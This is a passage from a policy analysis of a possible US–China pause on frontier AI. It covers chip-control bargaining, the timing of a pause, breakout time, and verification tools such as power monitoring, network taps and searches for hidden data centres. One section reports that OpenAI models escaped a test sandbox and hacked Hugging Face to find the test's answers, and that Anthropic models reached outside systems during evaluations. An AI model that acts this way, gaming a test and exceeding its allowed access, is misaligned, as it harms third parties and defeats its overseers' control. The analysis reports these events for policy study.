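A deal that preserved today's ratio would leave China with 15 units to America's 100. By this measure, China would do better without a deal in three of the four cases, and the threat would work only if Beijing doubted its own chip industry. The calculation changes if Beijing thinks the next year or two will decide the race. Under strict controls, the American lead doubles from six times to twelve in 2027, which would leave China with about 8 units, and Huawei's production in 2030 would come too late to change the outcome.

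Beijing must also believe that Washington will carry out the threat if China refuses and withdraw it if China agrees. Both are hard to believe at present. The administration sold access to chips for a share of the revenue in 2025, then tightened the rules in 2026, and Rhodium Group expects it to keep wavering. Washington also imposed the November rule without publicly asking for any restraint in return. A Chinese official who expects controls to tighten whatever China does has no reason to accept restraint in exchange for relief.

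Trade pressure on China would also hurt the United States, because China can restrict trade too. In October 2025 Washington suspended a rule against the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms to get Beijing to pause its restrictions on rare earths, an exchange that TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls a freeze-for-freeze agreement. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the November chip curbs could already strain relations. A broad threat would be even harder to sustain, since cutting most economic ties with China would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade (McFaul, *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, 2026).

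In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips" and argues for keeping safety talks apart from the economic contest. The AI talks are already part of the trade talks, so she has a good case for keeping at least the incident channel separate. Her argument is weaker for a pause, because a pause is itself an economic measure and the side that loses more will ask for compensation.

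Goldstein and Salib's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", also suggests a gentler bargain, in which the United States stops throttling China and China accepts a limit in return. The November rule would suit this bargain quite well, because Washington could suspend it for as long as both sides kept to an agreed pace, and China would gain something it could use immediately.

### A smaller exchange

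Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, avoids the question of ratios. It appeared shortly before the September talks and asked the two governments for five things:

- a direct line for urgent AI safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, serious enough to require pacing
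- a working group on how each side uses tests and restrictions to pace development
- a declaration that research on alignment and control should be public
- a joint statement from Trump and Xi about the danger of losing control

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, in a post that set out two principles for the talks. The United States should distinguish such threats from mere technological competition, and it should first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The think tank argues that Washington has nearly met the second demand unintentionally. Washington's June restrictions fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, while Chinese open models were exempt, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But Washington can't prove much to Beijing with an unpublished licensing system, as the think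 tank implies by demanding its publication.

Publishing safety research is the most unusual of the five requests, because the think tank thinks it could benefit the United States even if China published nothing. Chinese developers might build the methods into open models that people everywhere use, including Americans. But companies may resist giving such methods to competitors, because better control of a model often makes it a better product. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and became standard in commercial chatbots.

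By early December the governments had agreed on the direct line and on further talks, but had not announced a definition, a working group on pacing or a commitment to publish research. The think tank had also suggested that American officials begin by briefing the Chinese on the Hugging Face break-in and taking their questions. That would embarrass OpenAI but would not require either country to give up any chips.

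## Whether an early or a late pause is likelier

A pause could begin early, while leaders still dispute the danger and no country is close to a decisive advantage, or late, once most leaders see the danger and one country could gain such an advantage within months. Washington and Beijing are more likely to agree to a late pause, because they won't give up much to avoid a danger they doubt, but they are more likely to comply with an early one.

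December 2026 is still early in the politics of a pause, but it looks later inside the companies. Trump has called the danger a hoax, and Beijing has dismissed American warnings as fearmongering. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Axios reported that Anthropic disclosed in June that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code.

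In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from a model that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), bases a mathematical model of a pause on this scenario. If the scenario is roughly right, the two governments could go from thinking a pause premature to finding it unworkable within about two years. There might be little time when both wanted a pause and could still enforce one.

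### The case for an early pause

A state has less to gain by cheating on a pause while models are weaker. AI that could do most office work cheaply would earn far more than today's models, and companies, investors and finance ministries would resist a pause just before it arrived. But leaders act on what they expect to win, which may depend little on what current models can do. Trump wrote in September that whoever wins AI wins. If he and Xi both believe that, both are strongly tempted to cheat even with today's models.

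An early start would also leave more time to prepare inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that superintelligence may be close and that some developments in AI would rule out robust monitoring. For example, secret research might become harder to find if AI did most of the work and a project needed only a handful of people. But the extra time helps only if governments use it, and they may not start preparing until something frightens them. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, but three years later the two governments had no inspectors and no published definition of an AI incident.

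A month of pause may also do more good early. In a second paper, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, weighs what a month of safety research adds against the danger of keeping the current model running meanwhile. If m is the protection gained each month, A the total danger still ahead and w the monthly danger of standing still, a month of delay is worth

mA − w

As development proceeds, A shrinks and w grows. In the 18-month scenario, the value of a month falls steadily and turns negative around month 16, because by then the current model is already dangerous and little remains for new knowledge to protect.

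Many people who favor a later pause argue that stronger models will make safety research more productive. Gan tests this argument in a scenario where a 12-month pause moves research compute into safety work. The chance of catastrophe is 75% without a pause and 15% with a pause at the start. Starting immediately is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models. In that case, the best time to start is month nine, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

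These figures depend on a guess about how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. The scenario begins when AI fully automates coding, a point developers may not have reached by December 2026. Gan's result therefore supports pausing soon after that point, and is consistent with Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little.

An early pause could make a later one easier, since the two governments would already have the staff and the rules. But if they stopped for a year and nothing went wrong, voters and companies might conclude that the pause had been pointless and refuse another, even if it had prevented a disaster.

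### The case for a late pause

Governments have often waited for a shock before controlling a technology. Geopolitechs cites the Cuban missile crisis, shortly before the 1963 test ban, and the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on reporting nuclear accidents. These precedents don't show that a shock would produce a pause. The superpowers went on building warheads after 1963, and most countries with nuclear power kept their reactors running after Chernobyl. A comparable AI accident might lead to better alerts and a ban on some dangerous tests while development continued.

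Waiting also makes the rules easier to write. Amodei argued in June that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so early laws could easily have imposed useless duties and missed the real risks. By this year he thought the risks were "clearly here" and justified mandatory testing, with harsher measures to follow if models came to resemble nuclear material. He also mentions a drawback of waiting, the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A pause may therefore be hardest to enforce by the time leaders have the proof they waited for.

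Stronger evidence may also make leaders more afraid of each other than of the technology. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington in April by finding security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. An official could conclude that nobody should build such models, or that the country must not let a rival build a better one. Rendall and colleagues think that officials in a race might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

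Some leaders might accept such a risk even without a rival. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive now count. Anyone who also counts future generations would be much more cautious, but a politician near the end of his life may not count them.

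Delaying a pause can also take rivals past the point where they would still stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing firms whose capabilities can run ahead of what safety research can handle. In the strategy it studies, two equally advanced firms both pause if they are only slightly past the safe level, but both race if they are beyond a certain distance from it. The paper is about companies and profits, but states could behave similarly if catching up on safety would take so long that neither expected the other to wait.

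### Whether fear grows faster than the prize

A state will keep a pause if the chance that its rival catches it cheating in time is at least

(W − C) / (W − L)

In the earlier example, a pause that both sides keep is worth C = 60, and cheating is worth W = 100 if it succeeds and L = 20 if the rival finds out in time, so the chance of finding out in time must be at least 50% to deter cheating. Suppose that W has risen to 180 by the time of a late pause. The table shows how the required chance then depends on the chance that successful cheating causes a disaster, which the cheater values at zero.

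| Situation | Prize | Chance of disaster | Average value of cheating successfully | Required chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no fear | 100 | 0% | 100 | 50% |
| Late, no fear | 180 | 0% | 180 | 75% |
| Late, moderate fear | 180 | 25% | 135 | 65% |
| Late, strong fear | 180 | 50% | 90 | 43% |

The late pause is easier to keep than the early one only if fear of disaster grows enough to offset the bigger prize. In this example, the state would have to believe there was a 44% chance of disaster just to bring the requirement back to 50%. If it valued a disaster at −300 rather than zero, a 17% chance would be enough.

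Both governments have to fear disaster, because the less frightened one determines how good inspections must be. If China saw a 50% chance of disaster and the United States saw none, inspections with a 60% chance of catching a cheat would be good enough for China, but the United States would need 75%.

Success in safety research would also raise the required chance of detection. If researchers cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, cheating successfully would be worth 162 and the required chance of detection would rise to about 72%. The pause would be harder to keep, though the two states would also need it less.

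Very strong fear can also undermine a pause. To be deterred from cheating, a country must believe that its rival would resume development on finding out. Gan shows that this threat can fail when both sides think racing is extremely dangerous. Under the scenario's own figures, which give a race an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leading country would rather stay paused than resume development. About six months of safety research reduce the danger enough to make the threat credible. Roughly four months later, the inspections needed to deter cheating become more burdensome than either country would accept.

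### When cheating becomes too fast to catch

Detecting a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. Breakout time is how long a state that starts cheating would need to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose it is four months, inspectors need three months to find a secret project, and the other government needs two more to restart its own. The cheating state would gain its advantage a month before the other government had restarted, so even certain detection would not deter it. Two governments that both wanted the pause might still abandon it, because either could fall decisively behind if it wrongly trusted the other.

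AI that helps with AI research shortens breakout time. In Gan's version of the scenario, developers at full speed take about 15 months to get halfway from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, measured on an index of capability. The second half takes three. A secret project would have fewer chips, but in the model a tenth of the research compute still gives about a third of the speed. The model's equations then imply these times to reach the end of the scenario:

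| When the secret project starts | Full speed | A tenth of the compute, still growing | A tenth of the compute, not growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At automated coding | 18 months | 33 months | 100 months |
| Halfway to the end | 3 months | 8 months | 10 months |

Inspectors might have years to find a small project if the pause began at automated coding, but only months if the pause began halfway. These times depend on how much AI speeds up research, which is uncertain. A state might also gain a decisive advantage well before the end of the scenario, which would make breakout even faster.

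An early pause gets harder to police as it goes on. Gan considers a pause in which both countries stop improving their models but their compute keeps doubling every six months. While both countries comply, the visible gap between their models stays the same, but the time the second-place country would need to overtake the paused leader by cheating shrinks. It needs 12 months if it starts cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

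With the payoffs in Gan's main example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. At the start, inspectors can maintain that chance if they would find a secret project in about 31 months on average, but by the end of the second year they would have to find one in about 15. Inspections that fast would cost both countries more than they gain from the pause, so the agreement can last only about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its own development, the limit falls to about 11 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can check it, the limit rises to about 25 months.

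Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is enough to win. In the simulation, if the original leader restarts on schedule, it still reaches the end of the scenario first, so cheating helps only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack. The effect of growing compute applies more generally than the dates do. If the two governments also stopped adding chips, the time needed to overtake would stay constant, but China would probably refuse a freeze that left it with about a seventh of American compute.

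Faster checks would help at any stage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that near-real-time verification would make an agreement more stable, because a state that broke it could not gain much of a lead before being detected. Such a state might have to complete its decisive move within hours to win. If the two governments expect to need a late pause, they should therefore develop fast checks early, while slower ones are still adequate.

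### What the summer of 2026 changed

Several incidents that summer warned the two governments without causing a disaster. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one unreleased, when they escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI called it the first known autonomous AI cyberattack, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

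Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models, including an internal research model, had reached outside organisations' systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic announced a fourth incident in September, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* (2026).

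The known damage was small. But if developers can take days or longer to learn what their own models have done, a foreign government relying on them for information would probably learn even later.

The companies responded most. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. A week after OpenAI admitted its role, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and by mid-September the heads of the biggest companies had endorsed a slower pace. The breach probably sped up this change but did not start it, since Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism on June 4. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said they wanted the option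 of a pause rather than a pause itself.

The official talks made a little progress. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. The two governments agreed there on a direct line for incidents. The summer's events were an obvious argument for such a line, but they can't explain the dialogue itself, which Trump and Xi had already agreed to in May. Geopolitechs thought at the time that Mythos had brought AI safety back into relations between the two countries, so the earlier shock may have been a model's capabilities rather than anything it did without permission.

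Both governments rejected the executives' calls to slow down. In Shenzhen in November, they discussed tariff cuts covering roughly $60 billion, according to BigGo Finance, but left their "minimum guardrails" on AI undefined. The result was a promise to report accidents, as it was after Chernobyl.

All of these incidents involved American companies, so a Chinese official could see them as a reason for the United States to regulate itself, as the commentary on *Qiushi*'s website did. A serious accident with a Chinese model might do more to frighten both governments at once. The November *Qiushi* article on human survival suggests that some of the Party's readers are ready to take such a danger seriously, but it did not call for a slowdown.

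### A leader that pauses alone

If Beijing will not join, Washington could stop its own developers for a while and use the American lead to buy time. The pause could last longer than the lead itself, because China learns partly from American progress and would have less to learn from as it caught up. Suppose the gap between the two countries is G, Chinese developers close an amount a each month through their own research, and they close a further share δ of the gap by learning from American work. Then the gap shrinks each month by

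a + δG

Gan takes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. Both figures can be true only if about four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader. If Chinese developers relied entirely on their own research, they would close a six-month lead in six months. The real share is unknown, and the American lead may be six to nine months.

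The leader would also lose most of its lead by the middle of a year-long pause. On the same figures, a three-month pause erases about 41% of the original gap and a six-month pause about 69%. An American government that planned to stop for a year but resumed after six months would have less than a third of its lead left.

In Gan's simulation, a pause by one country looks almost as safe as a joint one for the first year. The chance of catastrophe is 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and 27% if both countries pause, compared with 80% if they race. But these figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country safely completes development. On that assumption, a joint 24-month pause lowers the risk to 7%. If the other country carries on and remains dangerous, the risk is still 79%.

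Timing matters even more when only one country slows down. A monthly ceiling on risk, which Lifland and colleagues prefer, barely slows a developer until its models become dangerous, then slows it sharply. When the leader adopts such a rule alone in Gan's simulation, the other country can catch up just as both have very capable models, and the global risk rises from 80% to 97%. Reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research spreads the delay over the whole period and lowers the risk to 41%. A government that can't get an agreement would therefore do better to slow down early and steadily than to wait for the most dangerous stage.

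Using up the US lead would also change any later negotiation. China might be more willing to accept a ceiling once it had caught up, since it would no longer be locked into second place. But equal rivals have less time to catch each other cheating, because either one moves ahead as soon as it secretly restarts. In Gan's example, a pause between equals can't work if a six-month lead is enough to win, but it can last about a year if winning takes a 12-month lead.

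Washington could limit its losses by pausing for three months and extending the pause only if China joined. If Beijing refused, Washington would still keep more than half of its lead. But Chinese developers would close the gap fastest during those months, so Beijing would have good reason to delay its answer.

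## How a pause could be checked

Inspectors checking a pause would need a list of each country's AI chips and data centres, proof that the list is accurate, evidence of what the listed chips are doing, and a way to look for chips missing from the list. By late 2026 researchers had published designs for each of these, but the trials they described covered single chips or a few racks of servers.

Most of the designs build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the paper proposes monitoring those chips. Software built into each chip would occasionally save part of whatever model was in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would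 pick chips at random, read the saved snapshots, and repeat parts of the recorded training to check that it produced them. A snapshot that matched no record would point to a secret run.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a secret run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. But an inspector can sample only chips on the list. Shavit also warned that companies already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, which might be impossible to add.

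*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) expands the idea into six layers of checks, each ideally strong enough to expose a violation on its own. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The three human layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues think the human layers could start with little preparation, but expect a state could get around the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It proposes many of the same tools, plus inspections of chip factories.

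### Declaring the chips and confirming the list

An agreement first has to define which chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. The strictest is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor both runs above 10²² and any cluster of more than 16 H100s. It is also the only one of the eight that would require owners to gather their chips in monitored facilities.

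If an H100 chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second in training, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the amount of training computation that MIRI's draft agreement would ban, while 10,000 would need three days. MIRI's drafters call their numbers guesses and expect separate agreements to settle the details of inspections, as happened with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspectors can check a declared building with existing methods. They can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, and install cameras to see whether anyone moves equipment. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, so permanent access has at least a domestic precedent.

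Factory records would show whether a declared chip total is plausible. Inspectors would have few companies to watch, because ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the high-speed memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track new chips this way. Their case is strongest for Nvidia's chips. Huawei relies on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, so American inspectors would need access to factories in China or would have to accept Beijing's figures.

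Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and located about 1.1 million of the rest in China without identifying their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a thorough search to trace many more but still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but a million chips is about ten times as many as a secret frontier project would need.

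Chips could also report their location. In one common design, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the methods fairly simple but warns that an owner could tamper with the chip or fake a GPS signal, and that current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent this. For instance, someone who extracted a chip's signing key could reply from one country while the chip ran in another. Location checks would therefore help catch smugglers but would be poor evidence if a government was trying to evade them.

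### Telling what the chips are doing

It is much easier to verify that a chip is off than what it is calculating. As a fallback, MIRI's draft requires owners to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors can't establish, and inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off. A full shutdown would cut off hundreds of millions of people who use existing models, so most proposals let companies keep serving customers. Inspectors then have to distinguish that work from training, which can run on the same chips.

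**Power.** Chips that train a large model calculate together, stop to exchange results, and start again about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the software recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter only has to take two readings a second.

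An operator can hide training's regular rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguised runs also needed 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no readings from a real data centre, and other work with a regular cycle can be mistaken for training. The latest models also learn by generating huge numbers of answers and keeping the good ones, a stage of training that looks a lot like serving customers.

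Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to a single Nvidia H200 and trained a detector on the chip's current while it was idle or serving a model. The detector flagged any other pattern. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At that rate, probes on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run would set off thousands together, but nobody has tested this. Kimpson's model was also tiny by frontier standards, at 168 million parameters. The test left out the disguise that most weakened the detector in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). That disguise cut the detector's success rate from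 97% in ordinary use to between 48% and 88%, before a further test restored it.

The detector's main weakness is that it learns from recordings made on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson included 90 seconds of training in the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly run some training of their own, disguised as well as a cheat's would be, to test whether the detector caught it.

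A power meter is far less useful for measuring *how much* work a chip has done. The energy a calculation uses depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. A power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9% if inspectors could also rerun the declared work and see the conditions under which it ran.

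In a data centre with 100,000 chips, hiding 5.9% of the compute would hide the full output of 5,900 chips. One of Lifland and colleagues' pacing rules would leave 5% of compute for development, so a company could double that allowance without power readings revealing it for certain. A real cheat might hide less than these upper limits, but power readings can't enforce a precise share.

**Taps and recomputation.** To learn what a workload was, inspectors need data from the network cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for every cable that links a data centre to the outside world. A check would go like this:

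1. The device computes a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but from which nobody can recover the data.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The developer keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the developer loads the matching data into a guarded facility that both sides have vetted.
4. Computers there repeat the work and report whether it matches the declaration, without showing the inspectors the model or the customers' messages.

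If the developer falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The design also does not need a processor that both governments trust. A simple optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the developer can confirm that only hashes have left the building.

The taps are meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving through the cables, but they don't directly prevent the work. A government could train a forbidden model inside a monitored site and keep it there until it was ready to expel the inspectors. Cankaya and colleagues propose adding taps between the chips to close this gap. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) adds that taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication, so someone has to search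 for hidden radios and spare cables. Recomputation is also difficult, because an AI model can give slightly different results when it runs twice on the same input. The test has to tolerate these differences without letting a cheat hide data in them.

Companies have begun to build and test these checks. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot with taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures. Those attacks are probably the most useful work under way, because a government can learn little about what a hostile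 state could do from a method tested only against its inventors' ideas of cheating.

**Slow links.** Inspectors could also wire the chips into small groups, with slow connections between the groups. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together in the usual way. Inspectors would only have to check the wiring, so this is one of the least intrusive options. It would stop working if developers learned to train well over slow connections, and Koopmanschap and Barten already count such methods among the trends that make limits harder to enforce.

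Some chips can already prove which software they are running. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes these features as a patchwork that engineers could extend across a whole data centre, alongside tamper-evident cameras whose footage outsiders could view. But a sabotaged chip could give a false report, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single technique can rule out sabotage of a chip's design or manufacture by a very capable state. American and Chinese inspectors would therefore have doubts about chips from the other country, such as those made by Huawei or Nvidia.

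In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya says full protection against hardware tampering is unlikely soon, if ever. Seals may show that somebody has opened a device, but an attacker can practise on copies until the seal looks untouched. Cankaya would therefore keep guards and cameras on site. The design uses existing parts, and Cankaya aims to install it in weeks or months for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. No one has shown that these goals are achievable. The two governments would also need a procedure for ambiguous results, because a hash mismatch could result from fraud, a software bug or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray.

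### Looking for chips nobody declared

None of these measures covers chips outside the monitored buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding those chips the part of verification most likely to fail as violations require less compute.

Satellites can identify a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s releases at least 10 megawatts of heat, usually through large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

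It is also hard to tell an AI data centre from any other kind in satellite images. Electricity records have a similar limitation, since metal smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines also draw power around the clock. An inspector would also need the host country's utilities to hand over those records. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could build secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s underground or inside existing factories, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) looks at the sea floor as another hiding place, and notes that nobody had seriously studied how detectable such sites would be.

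Nuclear inspectors use environmental sampling, which has no good equivalent for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, alongside material accounting, cameras and satellites. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the agency's tools with possible AI versions one by one. A swab can pick up uranium particles years after enrichment. Because a training run leaves no residue, the building looks like any other data centre once the operator has wiped the records and copied the model elsewhere.

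Whistleblowers might also expose a secret project, since it would need engineers, electricians and suppliers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer asylum to whistleblowers' families. But a reward in dollars is worth little to an engineer in a closed military compound, and Baker and colleagues admit that the method depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

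Intelligence agencies already intercept messages, recruit sources and trace payments, none of which requires the other side's consent. A tip about a violation would still need to be confirmed, for example by an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever done so. Governments might be just as reluctant to use a similar clause for AI, particularly if they expected a retaliatory request to inspect one of their own secret sites.

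### How small a secret project could be

Suppose the two countries ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, the limit in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A run's length in seconds is

total operations / (number of chips × operations per second on each chip)

If each chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run on 10,000 chips would take about 7.9 years to reach the limit and draw about 14 megawatts. A run on 100,000 chips would take about 290 days and draw about 140 megawatts. Few governments would wait eight years for a secret model, so one that cheated today would need a site close to the larger size, which satellites have a good chance of finding.

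However, developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, then after two years 10,000 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁷-operation model in less than 11 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the current best estimate of the improvement, around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows how long a secret cluster would need to match the 10²⁷-operation model.

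| Secret cluster | Power | Today | In two years, at 2× a year | In two years, at 10× | In two years, at 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 1.4 MW | 79 years | 20 years | 290 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 chips | 14 MW | 7.9 years | 2 years | 29 days | 28 hours |
| 100,000 chips | 140 MW | 290 days | 72 days | 3 days | 3 hours |

If the compute needed for a given task falls tenfold a year, a site too small for satellites to recognise could do in 2028 what takes a giant data centre today. If it only halves each year, even 10,000 chips would need two years to do the same work. Whether a compute limit would remain effective throughout a two-year pause therefore depends heavily on this rate, which nobody knows well.

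Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found two- to sixfold improvements a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and got a median of about tenfold, but its estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a figure higher than that median. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is close to what would matter to a cheater starting from behind.

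Progress would probably slow during a pause. Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement to better data, some of which comes from stronger models, and to methods that help mainly in large training runs. If nobody trains a stronger model or does a larger run, both sources should weaken. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that gains at very small scales may have been only about twentyfold over ten years, compared with an earlier general estimate of 22,000-fold. If so, a small secret project would benefit less from new methods than assumed in the table.

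A country that cheated would also gain very little by matching the ceiling, because both countries would already have models at that level. Suppose a useful lead took ten times as much compute. In two years' time, at the tenfold rate, 10,000 chips would need 290 days to gain that lead, compared with 29 days to match the ceiling. That is enough time for an intelligence agency to find evidence of cheating, though perhaps not enough for the other government to catch up afterwards.

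Negotiators could lower the limit as methods improve. If methods became ten times more efficient each year, a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to 10²⁵ after two years to hold capability at the same level. Each cut would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection, and inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. MIRI's draft starts with a ceiling a thousand times lower, which gives more initial margin but requires much more searching. It would also restrict research to slow the improvement in methods.

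### Checking research

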